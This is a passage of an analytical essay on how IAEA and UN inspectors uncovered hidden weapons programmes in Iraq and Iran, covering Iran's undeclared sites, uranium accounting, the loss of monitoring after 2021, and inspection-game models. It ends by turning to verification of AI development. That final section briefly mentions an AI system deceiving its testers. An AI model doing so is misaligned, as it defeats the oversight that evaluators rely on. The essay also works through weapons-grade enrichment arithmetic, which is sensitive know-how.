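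In January 2020 Iran refused to let inspectors into Marivan and Varamin, saying the agency had not given sufficient reasons. Iran agreed to let them in that August, after the agency said that, based on the information it then had, it had no further questions and would not request access to any more undeclared sites. Inspectors could not get into the control bunker at Marivan, and Iran demolished it a few months later. Iran said the bunker had sheltered bomb-disposal crews, but the agency pointed out that crews at an open-air range can stand further away. Iran suggested that the depleted uranium came from a mine that another country had worked at Marivan in the 1960s and 1970s.

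The agency concluded that Iran had carried out explosive tests at Marivan in 2003, four of them with a full-size system for a bomb. It also concluded that Iran had planned later tests that might have involved a small amount of uranium, but the agency does not know whether those tests took place.

**Lavizan-Shian.** The agency's warning in 2004 that the demolition could have removed traces of nuclear material was justified. In 2019 the agency found indications that somebody had drilled into a disc of uranium metal in 2003, and it later traced the work to Lavizan-Shian. It now believes the institute there had about 10 kg of undeclared uranium metal and used some of it in parts for at least two explosive tests. Inspectors searched the laboratory where Iran had made the metal but could not find the disc. They could not rule out that Iran had melted it down and mixed it with the declared stock.

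The agency declared the questions about Lavizan-Shian and Marivan "no longer outstanding" in 2022 and 2023. Albright and colleagues stress that the agency did not call the questions resolved. It had run out of ways to investigate them, and Iran had still not answered. Iran presents the declaration as clearing its name.

### The uranium that went missing in the waste

The inspectors also found a gap in Iran's uranium accounts without relying on spies. The uranium metal came from the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran, where Iran had conducted secret experiments between 1995 and 2000. Iran declared the experiments in 2003 and told the IAEA how much uranium was left in the waste. The agency sealed the waste but could not accurately measure the uranium in it. In 2014 it decided that a discrepancy of several kilograms was within the margin of error.

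In March 2022 Iran dissolved the waste at its plant in Esfahan, which at last allowed a precise measurement. Some other uranium had got into the tank, and Iran said it was residue from earlier use. The laboratory's uranium contained a known trace of uranium-236, an isotope almost absent from ordinary uranium, and the residue did not. The inspectors could therefore calculate how much of each was present from how much the residue had diluted the trace.

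Suppose Iran declared 300 kg of uranium in the waste, the tank holds 300 kg, and the uranium-236 level in the tank is 95% of the level in the laboratory's uranium. These numbers are invented.

Uranium from the laboratory = 300 × 0.95 = 285 kg

The total looks right, but only because an equal amount of residue has replaced the missing 15 kg. In the real case, the agency found a shortfall well beyond the margin of error. Iran objected that nothing could have gone missing because the waste had been under seal all along. But the seals show only that nobody took uranium out after 2003, so the shortfall means Iran's original declaration was wrong. Iran filed a corrected account in February 2024 and withdrew it that October.

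### The finding of June 2025

The IAEA concluded overall that Lavizan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan were "part of an undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s, as quoted in Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025). The agency had no credible sign that such a programme still existed. It also reported conclusive evidence that Iran had been collecting and analysing the agency's highly confidential documents, which Iran called slander. If the agency was right, Iran could have used the documents to learn what the inspectors knew and decide how much to admit.

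On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement for the first time since 2005. It based the finding on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities, and did not accuse Iran of building a bomb. Nineteen of the 35 members voted in favour and eleven abstained. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) lists China, Russia and Burkina Faso as the three votes against. The Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council until September 2026.

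Iran's mission had already answered the agency's report at length, arguing that Israel had forged the evidence, that Iran had declared all its nuclear material, and that the Board had closed these questions in 2015. But the Board had only stopped discussing past weapons research, and Iran's duty to declare its uranium had never lapsed. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* also finds the argument about 2015 unconvincing, though it adds that the old sites do not show whether Iran intends to build weapons in future. UN News (2025) reported that Iran announced a new enrichment plant after the vote, and Israel attacked the next day.

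### A correct answer, two decades late

The inquiry's defenders can point out that by 2015, more than two years before the raid on the archive, the agency had concluded that Iran ran an organised programme and stopped it in 2003. Nothing in the archive overturned this outline. Inspectors later found the shortfall in the laboratory's accounts through their own measurements. At Turquzabad they started from an Israeli tip, but waited for independent signs before acting on it and tested each of Iran's explanations.

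However, the 2015 assessment missed the plant at Varamin and understated how far the explosives work had gone. The agency corrected these errors only after it received new information, much of it apparently from the archive. Inspectors reached Varamin sixteen years after Iran had demolished most of it. If Iran had burned its files in 2003, they might never have gone there. Even the earlier inquiry depended on documents that somebody had smuggled out.

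The inspectors therefore learned where to look from stolen documents, and their own work made the documents much harder to dismiss as forgeries. The delay did limited harm because Iran had stopped the organised programme in 2003. If Iran had continued the programme, an inquiry this slow would have come far too late to prevent a bomb. The agency still cannot say whether the uranium from these sites has been used up, mixed into declared stocks or hidden somewhere else.

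## Continuous monitoring in Iran and its loss, 2015 to 2026

While the IAEA was still investigating Iran's past nuclear work, it gained an unusually close view of the current work. In July 2015 Iran agreed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. In return for sanctions relief, Iran agreed to keep no more than about 203 kg of enriched uranium and to enrich to no more than 3.67%, both for 15 years. For ten years it could enrich with only 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges. American officials calculated that within these limits Iran would need about a year to make enough material for a bomb. Inspectors had to detect any cheating early in that year, so the agreement gave them instruments that worked between visits.

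### How the monitoring worked

At Natanz the agency attached an online enrichment monitor to the pipes that carry uranium gas. Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays of a characteristic energy, so a detector beside the pipe can measure how much uranium-235 is inside. Pressure and temperature sensors are used to work out the total amount of gas in the pipe, and dividing the first figure by the second gives the enrichment level. Previously, inspectors had to take gas samples and wait for a laboratory to analyse them.

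Electronic seals also saved time. An inspector has to examine an ordinary metal seal to find out whether somebody has opened the container. An electronic seal sends light through a loop of optical fibre threaded through the lid or door, and records the time if anyone breaks the loop. The seals and monitors sent their data to IAEA rooms at the nuclear sites rather than live to Vienna, so the system still depended on Iran letting inspectors in.

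The JCPOA also covered equipment that contains no uranium, which ordinary safeguards accounting leaves out. A centrifuge's rotor is the tube that spins, and bellows are flexible joints between its sections. The deal required Iran to let inspectors count and number all its rotor tubes and bellows, and monitor the machines that made new ones, for 20 years. Every centrifuge needs a rotor, so if inspectors could account for every rotor, Iran had none to spare for a secret plant. The deal also let inspectors follow uranium ore concentrate from the ore-processing works to the conversion plant for 25 years, which closed much of the gap that had let Iraq build up a separate supply.

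The agreement set a 24-day deadline for resolving disputes over access to undeclared sites. If Iran objected to a visit, it had 14 days to settle the matter with the IAEA. If they failed, a commission of the agreement's eight members had seven days to decide, by at least five votes, what Iran must do. Iran then had three days to comply. The four Western governments and the EU could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

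Critics said that 24 days gave Iran time to clean a site. This objection is weak for work with uranium, since inspectors had found particles at the Kalaye workshop after months of obstruction and renovation, but stronger for weapons research that uses no uranium. The deadline also helped only if somebody invoked it. When Iran kept inspectors out of Marivan and Varamin in January 2020, the agency relied on the Additional Protocol instead and got in seven to eight months later. The United States had already left the JCPOA, so the remaining Western members had four votes and would have needed Russia's or China's to force a visit.

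From January 2016 until mid-2019, the IAEA reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, apart from two small excesses of heavy water. In July 2019 Iran exceeded the limit on its stock of enriched uranium and then the limit on enrichment level, and inspectors quickly confirmed both breaches. Iran had announced them, so their confirmation did not test whether the system could detect a secret breach. Until 2018, Iran was also keeping undeclared nuclear material or contaminated equipment at Turquzabad, and none of the new instruments detected it.

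### How the agency lost track

The IAEA used seals, cameras and visits to keep an unbroken record of where Iran's nuclear material and equipment were. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge, and lost it for centrifuges several years before losing it for uranium.

In May 2018 President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the JCPOA and brought back American sanctions, although the IAEA was reporting that Iran was complying. Iran responded by exceeding the deal's limits and later by cutting inspectors' access. The largest cuts came in February 2021, under a law that parliament had passed after assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the former head of the AMAD Plan. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, withheld the data recorded by the enrichment monitors and electronic seals, and closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors.

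As a stopgap, Iran agreed to leave the agency's cameras running in some places, store the recordings, and hand them over if the United States lifted sanctions. This could have preserved the record, although nobody outside Iran could see it. But in June 2021 saboteurs attacked a centrifuge workshop at Karaj and destroyed one of the cameras, and its recording went missing. In June 2022, after the Board criticised Iran over the undeclared sites, Iran removed 27 cameras and other JCPOA equipment. The agency has never received the stored recordings.

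Inspectors continued to visit the enrichment plants under the ordinary safeguards agreement. *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (Rauf, 2025) reports that inspectors had verified more than 20,000 centrifuges at three plants before the attacks of June 2025. They therefore knew how many centrifuges were running there and how much declared uranium Iran had, but they did not know how many more centrifuges Iran had made since 2021 or where it kept them.

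Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the Board found Iran in non-compliance, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA stopped inspecting when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The agency could no longer check the uranium at the bombed sites, which included almost all of the material most useful for making a bomb.

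### Why later visits cannot fill the gap

If inspectors counted 1,000 rotors, stayed away for two years and found 3,000 when they returned, they could not tell from the rotors alone whether Iran had made 2,000 in the meantime or had made 2,500 and hidden 500. Purchase records, worn tools and interviews with staff would help them estimate how many Iran had made, but most of this evidence would come from Iran. A camera running on the production line throughout those two years would have shown how many Iran made.

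The record of the uranium stock is easier to restore. Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, says the agency has data from just before the attacks on the amount, enrichment and storage cylinders of Iran's declared stock. If Iran showed inspectors every cylinder with its seal intact, the inspectors could recover most of what they knew before the attacks. The Jerusalem Post reported that Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told reporters that inspectors on any visit would first check whether the seals were intact and whether any material was missing.

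The bombing makes this harder, because Iran may truthfully say that some of the uranium is under rubble. Inspectors would have to search through concrete, damaged records, unexploded munitions and scattered uranium compounds. If they could estimate the amount in the debris only to within 10% of the original stock of uranium enriched to 60%, they could be wrong by 44 kg, which is enough for a bomb. Iraq created the same difficulty when it secretly blew up its missiles, but in Iran other governments did most of the damage.

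### The missing uranium

The IAEA used Iran's declarations, its own measurements and the plants' operating records to estimate Iran's uranium stock as of the day the attacks began. It had measured 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, and estimated the rest. The 60% uranium was enough for the ten bombs Grossi had warned of, but Iran also held much larger amounts at lower enrichment. The table covers all the uranium Iran held as gas. Multiplying each amount by its enrichment gives the most uranium-235 it can contain, and dividing that by 25 kg gives the number of significant quantities. For uranium below 20%, the IAEA uses 75 kg instead, because a state would have to enrich it much further.

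| Enriched up to | Uranium | Uranium-235, at most | Significant quantities, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 440.9 kg | 264.5 kg | 10.6 |
| 20% | 184.1 kg | 36.8 kg | 1.5 |
| 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 301.2 kg | 4.0 |
| 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 47.8 kg | 0.6 |

The JCPOA allowed Iran to hold uranium containing about 7 kg of uranium-235, a tenth of a significant quantity. These figures measure nuclear material, not finished weapons.

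Iran could in principle use 60% uranium in a bomb, but Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, writes that the device would be large and unwieldy. She thinks Iran would more likely enrich the uranium to 90% first. Going from 60% to 90% is a small step, because enrichment mostly consists of removing uranium-238, and Iran has already removed nearly all of it. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. Uranium enriched to 60% has two atoms of uranium-238 for every three of uranium-235, and at 90% it has one for every nine.

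Suppose a plant enriches the whole 440.9 kg to 90% and discards waste that still contains 20% uranium-235:

440.9 × (60 − 20) ÷ (90 − 20) = 252 kg of weapons-grade uranium

That would be enough for nine bombs instead of ten, because some of the uranium-235 stays in the waste. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. By the standard formula, each kilogram made this way takes about 2.2 units, compared with roughly 190 if the plant starts from natural uranium. The 27.8 kg needed for one bomb would take about 62 units. If an advanced centrifuge does five units a year, 170 of them could enrich that much in about four weeks.

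How easily Iran could hide this work depends on the uranium it starts with. Georg Steinhauser, a radiochemist quoted in DW's *Can inspectors return to Iran's nuclear sites?* (2026), argued that enrichment takes place in large, conspicuous plants, and that nobody could secretly build a bomb in a basement. His argument is sound for a programme that starts from natural uranium, but much weaker for one that starts at 60%, which would need far fewer centrifuges. Even Fordow, which Western leaders thought suspiciously small, had room for about 3,000. A few hundred uncounted centrifuges would not have mattered much while inspectors were checking the uranium every month, and would be of little use to Iran without it, but the agency has now lost track of both the centrifuges and the uranium.

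The most enriched uranium is also easy to move. Rauf estimates it would fit in 16 or more cylinders, each about a metre long and 12 cm across. Diplomats have said Iran stored much of it in tunnels at Isfahan, where the country converts uranium, and the IAEA and Western governments believe most of it survived, according to ThePrint. In February 2026 the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance, but satellite images could not show what the vehicles were carrying.

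### Attempts to bring the inspectors back

Inspectors returned to Iran in August 2025 to check the nuclear power station at Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel. Rauf writes that Russia insisted on this inspection. On 9 September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, met in Cairo and agreed procedures for inspecting all declared sites, including the bombed ones. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) called the agreement only a fragile first step because it set no dates.

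The Cairo agreement also faced another deadline. Under the JCPOA, a member could bring back the UN's old sanctions by lodging a complaint, and no other power could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany had started this process in August, and offered to delay it if Iran readmitted inspectors and met other conditions. They did not reach a deal with Iran, and the three governments treated the sanctions as back in force from 28 September. Davenport reports that Iran took no steps to carry out the Cairo agreement. Iran formally cancelled it on 20 November, after the Board passed a resolution demanding full cooperation and information about the uranium.

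By late February 2026 Iran had let the inspectors into every undamaged facility that held nuclear material, but it had given them no access to the damaged facilities and no report on what was left there.

Grossi attended talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, and technical discussions were due to follow in Vienna the next week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The IAEA stopped its inspections a second time. In satellite images, it saw damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz, severe damage to a heavy-water plant, and damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr. The strikes on nuclear sites were lighter than those of 2025, but they ended even the partial access that inspectors had over the winter.

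In June the two governments signed an interim accord. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) describes it as a 14-point memorandum of broad agreements in principle to end the war. It allowed 60 days for talks on the harder questions, including the nuclear programme. Grossi said complying with the accord meant letting inspectors in. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said Iran had no plans to do so, and that the matter would have to be settled in a final agreement, after progress on lifting sanctions.

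No final agreement followed, and inspectors did not get into the bombed sites. Since the war began they have inspected only Bushehr, in early June and in mid-September. In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council, a step it had put off the year before. The referral was the first in 20 years, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), but it was largely symbolic, since China and Russia can veto new sanctions.

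### The plant at Isfahan

The IAEA has never seen the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant, one of four enrichment plants that Iran has declared. Iran reported it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the Israeli attack began that morning. If Iran had still been applying modified Code 3.1, it would have had to report the plant when it decided to build it.

In February 2026 Iran told the agency that the plant had been "subjected to" military attacks, without saying where it was or whether it had contained uranium. The agency offered to examine the design at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran if it could not yet visit the site. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency's report of 13 November, in which the agency says it still "does not know IFEP's exact location" (IFEP is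 the plant). Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran stored the enriched uranium. Nobody outside Iran has confirmed this, or that Iran had installed centrifuges there that survived. If both are true, Iran would have the uranium and the means to enrich it further in one place.

### The dispute over access

At the Board's meeting in November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* quotes them as saying that, according to Grossi, no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from reaching the bombed sites. The agency maintains that Iran's safeguards agreement remains in force during a war, and that Iran cannot make cooperation conditional on an end to threats.

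Iran replies that the attacks caused the problem and that it cannot carry out normal safeguards while the United States threatens more attacks. It also points to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. Iran argues that the United States, as a member of the IAEA's Board, would inevitably learn what the inspectors found, and that nobody can guarantee it would not use the information to choose targets. Iranian officials have accused Grossi of passing sensitive information to the United States and Israel, according to *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (Rahman, 2026), an article sympathetic to Iran.

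Iran's fear of attack is reasonable. Its enemies attacked twice in nine months while it was negotiating with Washington, and they have said they might do so again. Inspectors most need to know the locations of the surviving uranium and the Isfahan plant, which an attacker would also most want to know. Coe and Vaynman modelled this trade-off between transparency and security. It is harsher in Iran than it was in Iraq because inspectors can hardly verify the uranium without learning where it is.

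But the danger does not explain everything Iran has refused. The attackers already know where Natanz and Fordow are, so they would learn less from inspections of the wreckage there. Iran also has not said how much of the uranium survived, which it could do without revealing where it is. The Associated Press reports that the agency has asked Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" towards the inspectors' return.

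Some of Iran's conditions also have little to do with safety. On 29 November the head of its atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA could not demand inspections of the attacked sites while it was unwilling to condemn the attacks. A condemnation would not prevent further attacks, and Grossi had told the Board on the first day of the 2025 war that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities. Gharibabadi's demand for progress on sanctions suggests that Iran also wants to bargain over access. None of this proves that Iran is building a bomb, since a government that had done nothing with its uranium would have the same reasons to hide it from bombers and to seek concessions for showing it.

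Eslami's latest account is in a 7 December report from Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026). He said that no IAEA inspectors were in the country, that Iran's leader had not authorised talks, and that Iranian experts could rebuild the damaged installations.

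## What revealed the hidden programmes and what inspection missed

Inspectors learned of most of these secrets from others, then did much of the work of proving them. The table compares the seven episodes. Iraq had no stocks of banned weapons to hide in 2002–2003, so the row for those years gives the evidence against the American estimate instead.

| Episode | What the state hid | For how long | What first exposed it | What confirmed it |
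|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's nuclear programme | Uranium enrichment and bomb design | 1982 to 1991 | A defector and satellite images | Inspectors' photographs, then Iraq's own files |
| Iraq's biological weapons | Bulk production of anthrax and botulinum toxin | 1988 to 1995 | Accounting, using suppliers' figures | Iraq's admissions and the Haidar farm papers |
| Iraq's security services | Papers and traces of earlier lies, but no stocks of weapons | From 1991 | Hussein Kamel's defection and the farm papers | Old aerial images, and records captured in 2003 |
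| Iraq in 2002–2003 | No stocks of banned weapons | – | Inspections that found none | The Iraq Survey Group's search |
| Iran's enrichment plants | Kalaye Electric and Natanz, later Fordow | 1985 to 2002; Fordow until 2009 | Foreign intelligence, and exiles who made Natanz public | Visits and environmental sampling |
| Iran's weapons research | The AMAD Plan, and a uranium plant at Varamin | Late 1990s to about 2005; Varamin for longer | Smuggled documents | Sampling, a new measurement of old waste, and the stolen archive |
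| Iran since 2021 | Newly made centrifuges, and since June 2025 the enriched uranium | Still out of sight | Iran announced the cuts in access | Nothing yet |

Outsiders supplied the first good lead in four of the five episodes in which a real secret came out. In the fifth, which concerned biological weapons, UNSCOM did the calculations itself but needed sales figures from foreign governments. No site visit, announced or unannounced, was the first to expose a hidden programme. The inspectors who noticed the oversized electricity supplies at Tuwaitha and Tarmiya came closest.

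Inspectors were much better at confirming leads than at finding them. In 2002 the American intelligence agencies had plenty of leads but nobody in Iraq to test them, and they were badly wrong about its weapons programmes.

Most cases needed several methods. UNMOVIC lists six that together exposed Iraq's work on the nerve agent VX. Purchase records showed that Iraq had bought large amounts of the ingredients, and former suppliers backed this up. Searches turned up some documents, interviews with scientists exposed gaps in Iraq's declarations, and defectors described the work on weapons. Laboratories then found traces of decayed VX.

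Purchases were especially hard to hide. UNMOVIC counted more than 200 foreign suppliers behind Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes, and about 80 branches of foreign banks that handled the payments. Purchase records help inspectors only if the sellers cooperate. Iran bought its centrifuge designs through Abdul Qadeer Khan's smuggling network, and inspectors didn't find out until some sixteen years later.

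### Evidence that inspectors overlooked

Inspectors sometimes saw evidence without recognising it. In September 1991 they supervised the destruction of empty bombs at Muthanna, Iraq's main chemical weapons plant, without recording the markings. Some of the bombs turned out to be for biological agents. The inspectors did not yet know that Iraq had a biological programme, so they had no reason to write the markings down.

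Laboratories could not find anthrax in some early samples because Iraq had mixed in disinfectants. UNMOVIC reports that the same samples tested positive for Iraq's anthrax strain once techniques had improved, and it recommends keeping samples for 15 years. Inspectors were themselves responsible for the delay with VX. They found traces on production equipment only in 1997, after they had established that Iraq made the agent there.

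Inspectors also assumed that Iraq would take the same safety precautions as their own countries. Iraq accepted the danger to its workers and made biological weapons at Al Hakam without safety barriers to protect them. Tucker, who served as an UNSCOM inspector, writes that many of his colleagues thought the plant could not have made such weapons because it lacked those barriers.

Inspectors could also find gaps in a country's account without outside help. When Iraq said that only ten scientists had worked on biological defence, UNSCOM noticed that its list had senior officials and technicians but no middle managers. UNSCOM eventually identified more than 150 scientists and senior technicians.

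### Which informants were right

| Source | Claim | Was it true? | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer who fled Iraq in 1991 | Iraq was enriching uranium with giant magnets | Yes | Inspectors photographed the magnets |
| Hussein Kamel, 1995 | Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons | Essentially | The search after the 2003 invasion |
| Curveball, 2000–2001 | Iraq made biological weapons on lorry trailers | No, he invented it | UNMOVIC found a wall across the trailers' supposed route, and the post-war search found no such plants |
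| Iranian exiles, 2002 | Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz | Yes | Satellite photographs, then visits |
| Documents smuggled out of Iran | Iran had run an organised weapons project | Broadly | Visits to workshops named in them, and later the archive |

It would have been hard to tell which of these sources to believe from how convincing they sounded. Curveball's reports were detailed and technically accurate, while Kamel contradicted himself. The exiles wanted to bring down Iran's government, which gave them a motive to invent things, but they were right.

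An informant's claim was more useful when someone could test it against evidence the informant did not control. The claims from the engineer and the exiles were tested this way. Satellite pictures of the wall already contradicted Curveball's account, but the analysts explained them away. Kamel's claim that Iraq had no weapons left was much harder to test, because confirming it would have required searching the whole country rather than visiting a single plant.

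Even an honest informant's information could arrive too late. According to UNMOVIC, weeks or months could pass before a defector's information reached inspectors. The delay mattered little if the information was about a building, but Iraq could have moved a missile several times by then.

Few people dared to inform. James Phillips's *Disarming Iraq* (Heritage Foundation, 2002) quotes David Kay's account of the first defector to describe the calutrons, who had faked his own death in a road accident. Within two months a journalist reported that he was alive, and Kay said the regime killed his family "down to second cousins". Phillips also cites Iraqi documents showing that 85% of the scientists who defected never contacted a Western government. He was arguing for a tougher line on Iraq and presents the mobile biological laboratories as fact, so the figure needs some caution. But if it is roughly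 right, inspectors heard from only a small share of the people who could have helped them.

### Did monitoring deter Iraq?

UNMOVIC claims that monitoring was "instrumental in preventing a resumption of proscribed activities". Its best evidence is about missiles. Iraq ran some banned missile projects in secret in 1992 and 1993, stopped them once the monitoring system was fully working, and returned to banned missile work between 1999 and 2002, when the inspectors were gone. This timing is what one would expect if monitoring deterred the work. UNMOVIC adds that Kamel and other senior Iraqis described the inspections as a deterrent.

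The secret projects also show that having inspectors in the country was not enough. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports that Iraq began developing a missile called the J-1 around August 1991 without telling UNSCOM. The Security Council had imposed its ban four months earlier, and inspection teams were already at work. Iraq also used the name of an artillery rocket, Ababil, as cover for banned missiles. In November 1995, UNSCOM discovered that Iraq had been secretly buying missile guidance equipment. This also fits poorly with UNMOVIC's account, unless Iraq bought the equipment before the monitoring began.

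The evidence from 1999 to 2002 is weaker for other weapons. If monitoring had been the main restraint on Iraq, it should have resumed making chemical and biological weapons once the inspectors left. The CIA assumed something like this in October 2002, when it stated that Iraq had kept up its chemical weapons effort and energised its missile programme since inspections ended, but it was right only about the missiles. The Iraq Survey Group's findings suggest that Saddam was waiting for sanctions to end, not just for the inspectors to leave.

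Inspectors may have done more by destroying equipment than by deterring anyone. They had demolished Al Hakam and Iraq's chemical weapons plants, but Iraq could legally keep factories for missiles with a range of up to 150 km, so it had less to rebuild when it decided to extend their range. UNMOVIC found that Iraq had also undone some of the destruction by welding back pieces that inspectors had ordered it to cut out of a bowl for mixing missile fuel and two casting chambers.

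Iraq often stopped using a machine once a camera was pointed at it. This may have prevented banned work or only moved it to another machine.

### When cheating pays

Game theorists have a simple model of deterrence, which Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, applies to arms control. A state that keeps to the rules gets 0. A state that cheats gains b if it gets away with it and loses c if inspectors catch it, which happens with probability p. Cheating is a bad bet if

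(1 − p)b − pc < 0, or p > b/(b + c)

If success is worth 1 to a cheat and the penalty for getting caught is 4, inspectors need to catch only 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of cheats to deter cheating. If the Security Council is divided and the worst a cheat can expect is a mild resolution, the penalty might fall to 0.5. Inspectors would then have to catch 1/(1 + 0.5), or 67%, which is more than three times as many.

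Avenhaus also allows for false alarms, which hurt states that obey the rules. If an honest state has a chance a of being wrongly accused, at a cost of f, the condition becomes

p > (b + af)/(b + c)

He assumes that a false alarm harms a state less than getting caught. In Iraq it could do as much harm, because the embargo stayed in place either way. If f is also 4 and an honest state has an even chance of being punished, inspectors must catch 60% of cheats. If punishment is certain whatever the state does, they must catch 100%, and no inspector can deter it from cheating. Madeleine Albright pushed Iraq towards this situation by saying that sanctions would last until Saddam was gone.

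### Why routine visits miss a secret site

The model depends on p, the chance of being caught, which can be very different for two sites in the same country. Suppose a state has ten declared sites, and each year inspectors visit five of them at random and always notice cheating at the sites they visit. A state that cheats at one of the ten has a 50% chance of being caught each year, well above the 20% that deters it. If it cheats instead at an eleventh site that it has not declared, these visits create no risk of detection.

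The risk at the secret site comes from leads. If there is a 10% chance each year that a defector or a satellite image points to it, and an 80% chance that inspectors who follow up will find proof, then p is 0.1 × 0.8, or 8% a year. This adds up over time:

Risk over n years = 1 − 0.92ⁿ

The risk is 15% after two years and 22% after three, so a three-year project is slightly too risky if the penalty is 4. If the penalty is 0.5, the state could continue for 13 years before the risk passed 67%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a state would prefer a quick project at a secret site, and why a weak penalty matters most where detection is slow.

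The 80% is probably too high for Iraq. Tucker writes that the first surprise visits to undeclared sites were very productive, but that after 1992 inspectors repeatedly found nothing. He partly blames Iraqi spies, who bugged the inspectors' rooms and worked inside UNSCOM's Baghdad office. A panel of former inspectors quoted by Phillips thought that only about six of UNSCOM's 260 inspections had surprised the Iraqis. Another reason inspectors found nothing is that Iraq had already destroyed most of what they were looking for, though neither Tucker nor the panel could have known this for certain.

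Timing matters at declared sites too, because a state can count visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) works out how an inspector with only a few visits should spread them. Suppose the inspector has one visit to make in three months, the state wants to cheat once, and the penalty for being caught equals the gain from cheating undetected. The inspector should then visit in the first month with probability 1/4. If that month passes without a visit, the inspector should visit in the second with probability 1/3, and otherwise in the third.

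A state that cheats in the first month gains 1 with probability 3/4 and loses 1 with probability 1/4, so its expected gain is 0.5. Its expected gain is also 0.5 if it waits until after the visit to cheat, because there is an even chance that the visit comes early enough to leave a month free of inspection. Von Stengel shows that if the inspector commits to such a schedule in advance, the state will comply as long as any visits remain, but nothing will deter it from cheating once they run out. Iraq's missile engineers were in much the same position after inspections stopped in December 1998, although nobody had planned for them to stop.

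### What a united Security Council could do

UNMOVIC lists unity among the Council's permanent members as its first lesson, and says Iraq tried to exploit every division. In the early years, the Council could force Iraq to give inspectors access. Tucker recounts that in May 1991 Iraq rejected the inspectors' detailed powers, and accepted them only under heavy pressure, including an implicit threat of force. In July 1992, inspectors expected to find missile documents in the Agriculture Ministry, but Iraq kept them out for 17 days, until the Council threatened military action.

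By 1997 such threats were harder to make. According to The Conversation, France and Russia wanted to end inspections and lift sanctions sooner, while the United States and Britain wanted to keep up the pressure.

Even in the early years, a united Council could not always prevent concealment. It got inspectors into the Agriculture Ministry, but only after 17 days, which was enough time to remove documents. Iraq hid its biological weapons for four years while the Council was at its most united. While the Council was passing resolutions against Iran, Iran went on secretly building Fordow. A united Council can raise the penalty for hiding a programme, but that does little to deter a state that expects to avoid detection or wants the weapon badly enough.

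UNMOVIC suggests that Iraq might not have destroyed its weapons in secret if resolution 687 had specified penalties for breaking the disarmament procedure. This is plausible, but Iraq was already under an embargo that cost it most of its oil income. A promise to reward an honest inventory might have worked better.

### What the table leaves out

The table contains only secrets that somebody discovered. Suppose there are twenty secret programmes. Ten buy their equipment abroad, and eight of these are discovered. The other ten make everything at home, and only one is discovered. Anyone studying the nine known programmes might overestimate how useful suppliers' records are for catching a cheat, because eight of the nine used foreign suppliers. Nine of the eleven programmes still hidden would have no foreign suppliers.

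UNMOVIC concluded that an effective inspection system would always find at least part of a large, guarded programme. It could not have known this from its own discoveries. The Iraq Survey Group's post-war search provides better evidence for Iraq, because it found smaller secrets but no large weapons programme that the inspectors had missed. The group's *Resolving the Retained Scud-Variant Missile Question* describes Iraqi records listing the serial numbers of all 819 Scud missiles. Iraq reportedly never showed the UN these records, which might have helped it prove that it had no missiles left.

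Nobody has searched Iran in this way. The stolen archive gives a partial check on the inspectors' work up to 2003, and it exposed sites they had not known about. There is no comparable check on later years.

Two countries are also a small sample, and Iraq was an unusual one. Tucker points out that it had enough oil money and trained scientists to pursue several routes to a weapon at once, build duplicate plants and pay for elaborate disguises. Few other states could afford this. A poorer state might hide its work less well, or have a much smaller programme with less to notice. The seven episodes are also not independent, since the IAEA looked for undeclared sites in Iran with methods it had adopted after its failure in Iraq.

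Iraq and Iran also resisted the inspectors, whereas South Africa and Libya admitted their past weapons programmes and invited inspectors to verify what they said. UNMOVIC notes that the inspections in South Africa and Libya went smoothly and that the inspectors accepted both countries' declarations. A gap in the records looks less suspicious when the state has volunteered the rest and lets inspectors ask about the gap. But a state that disclosed most of its programme and hid one part could have had equally smooth inspections.

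## Inspecting states and companies that might hide AI development

Several researchers have proposed agreements in which states would limit development of the most powerful AI systems, or test them before release, and inspectors would check compliance. As in Iraq and Iran, any deception would come from people. A government might run a secret data centre, or a company might misreport what it was building. An AI system that deceives its testers is a separate problem.

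A developer trains an AI model by running enormous amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips, often for months. This produces a file of numbers called the model's weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Verification proposals focus on the chips because inspectors can count them.

### What the proposals borrow from nuclear inspection

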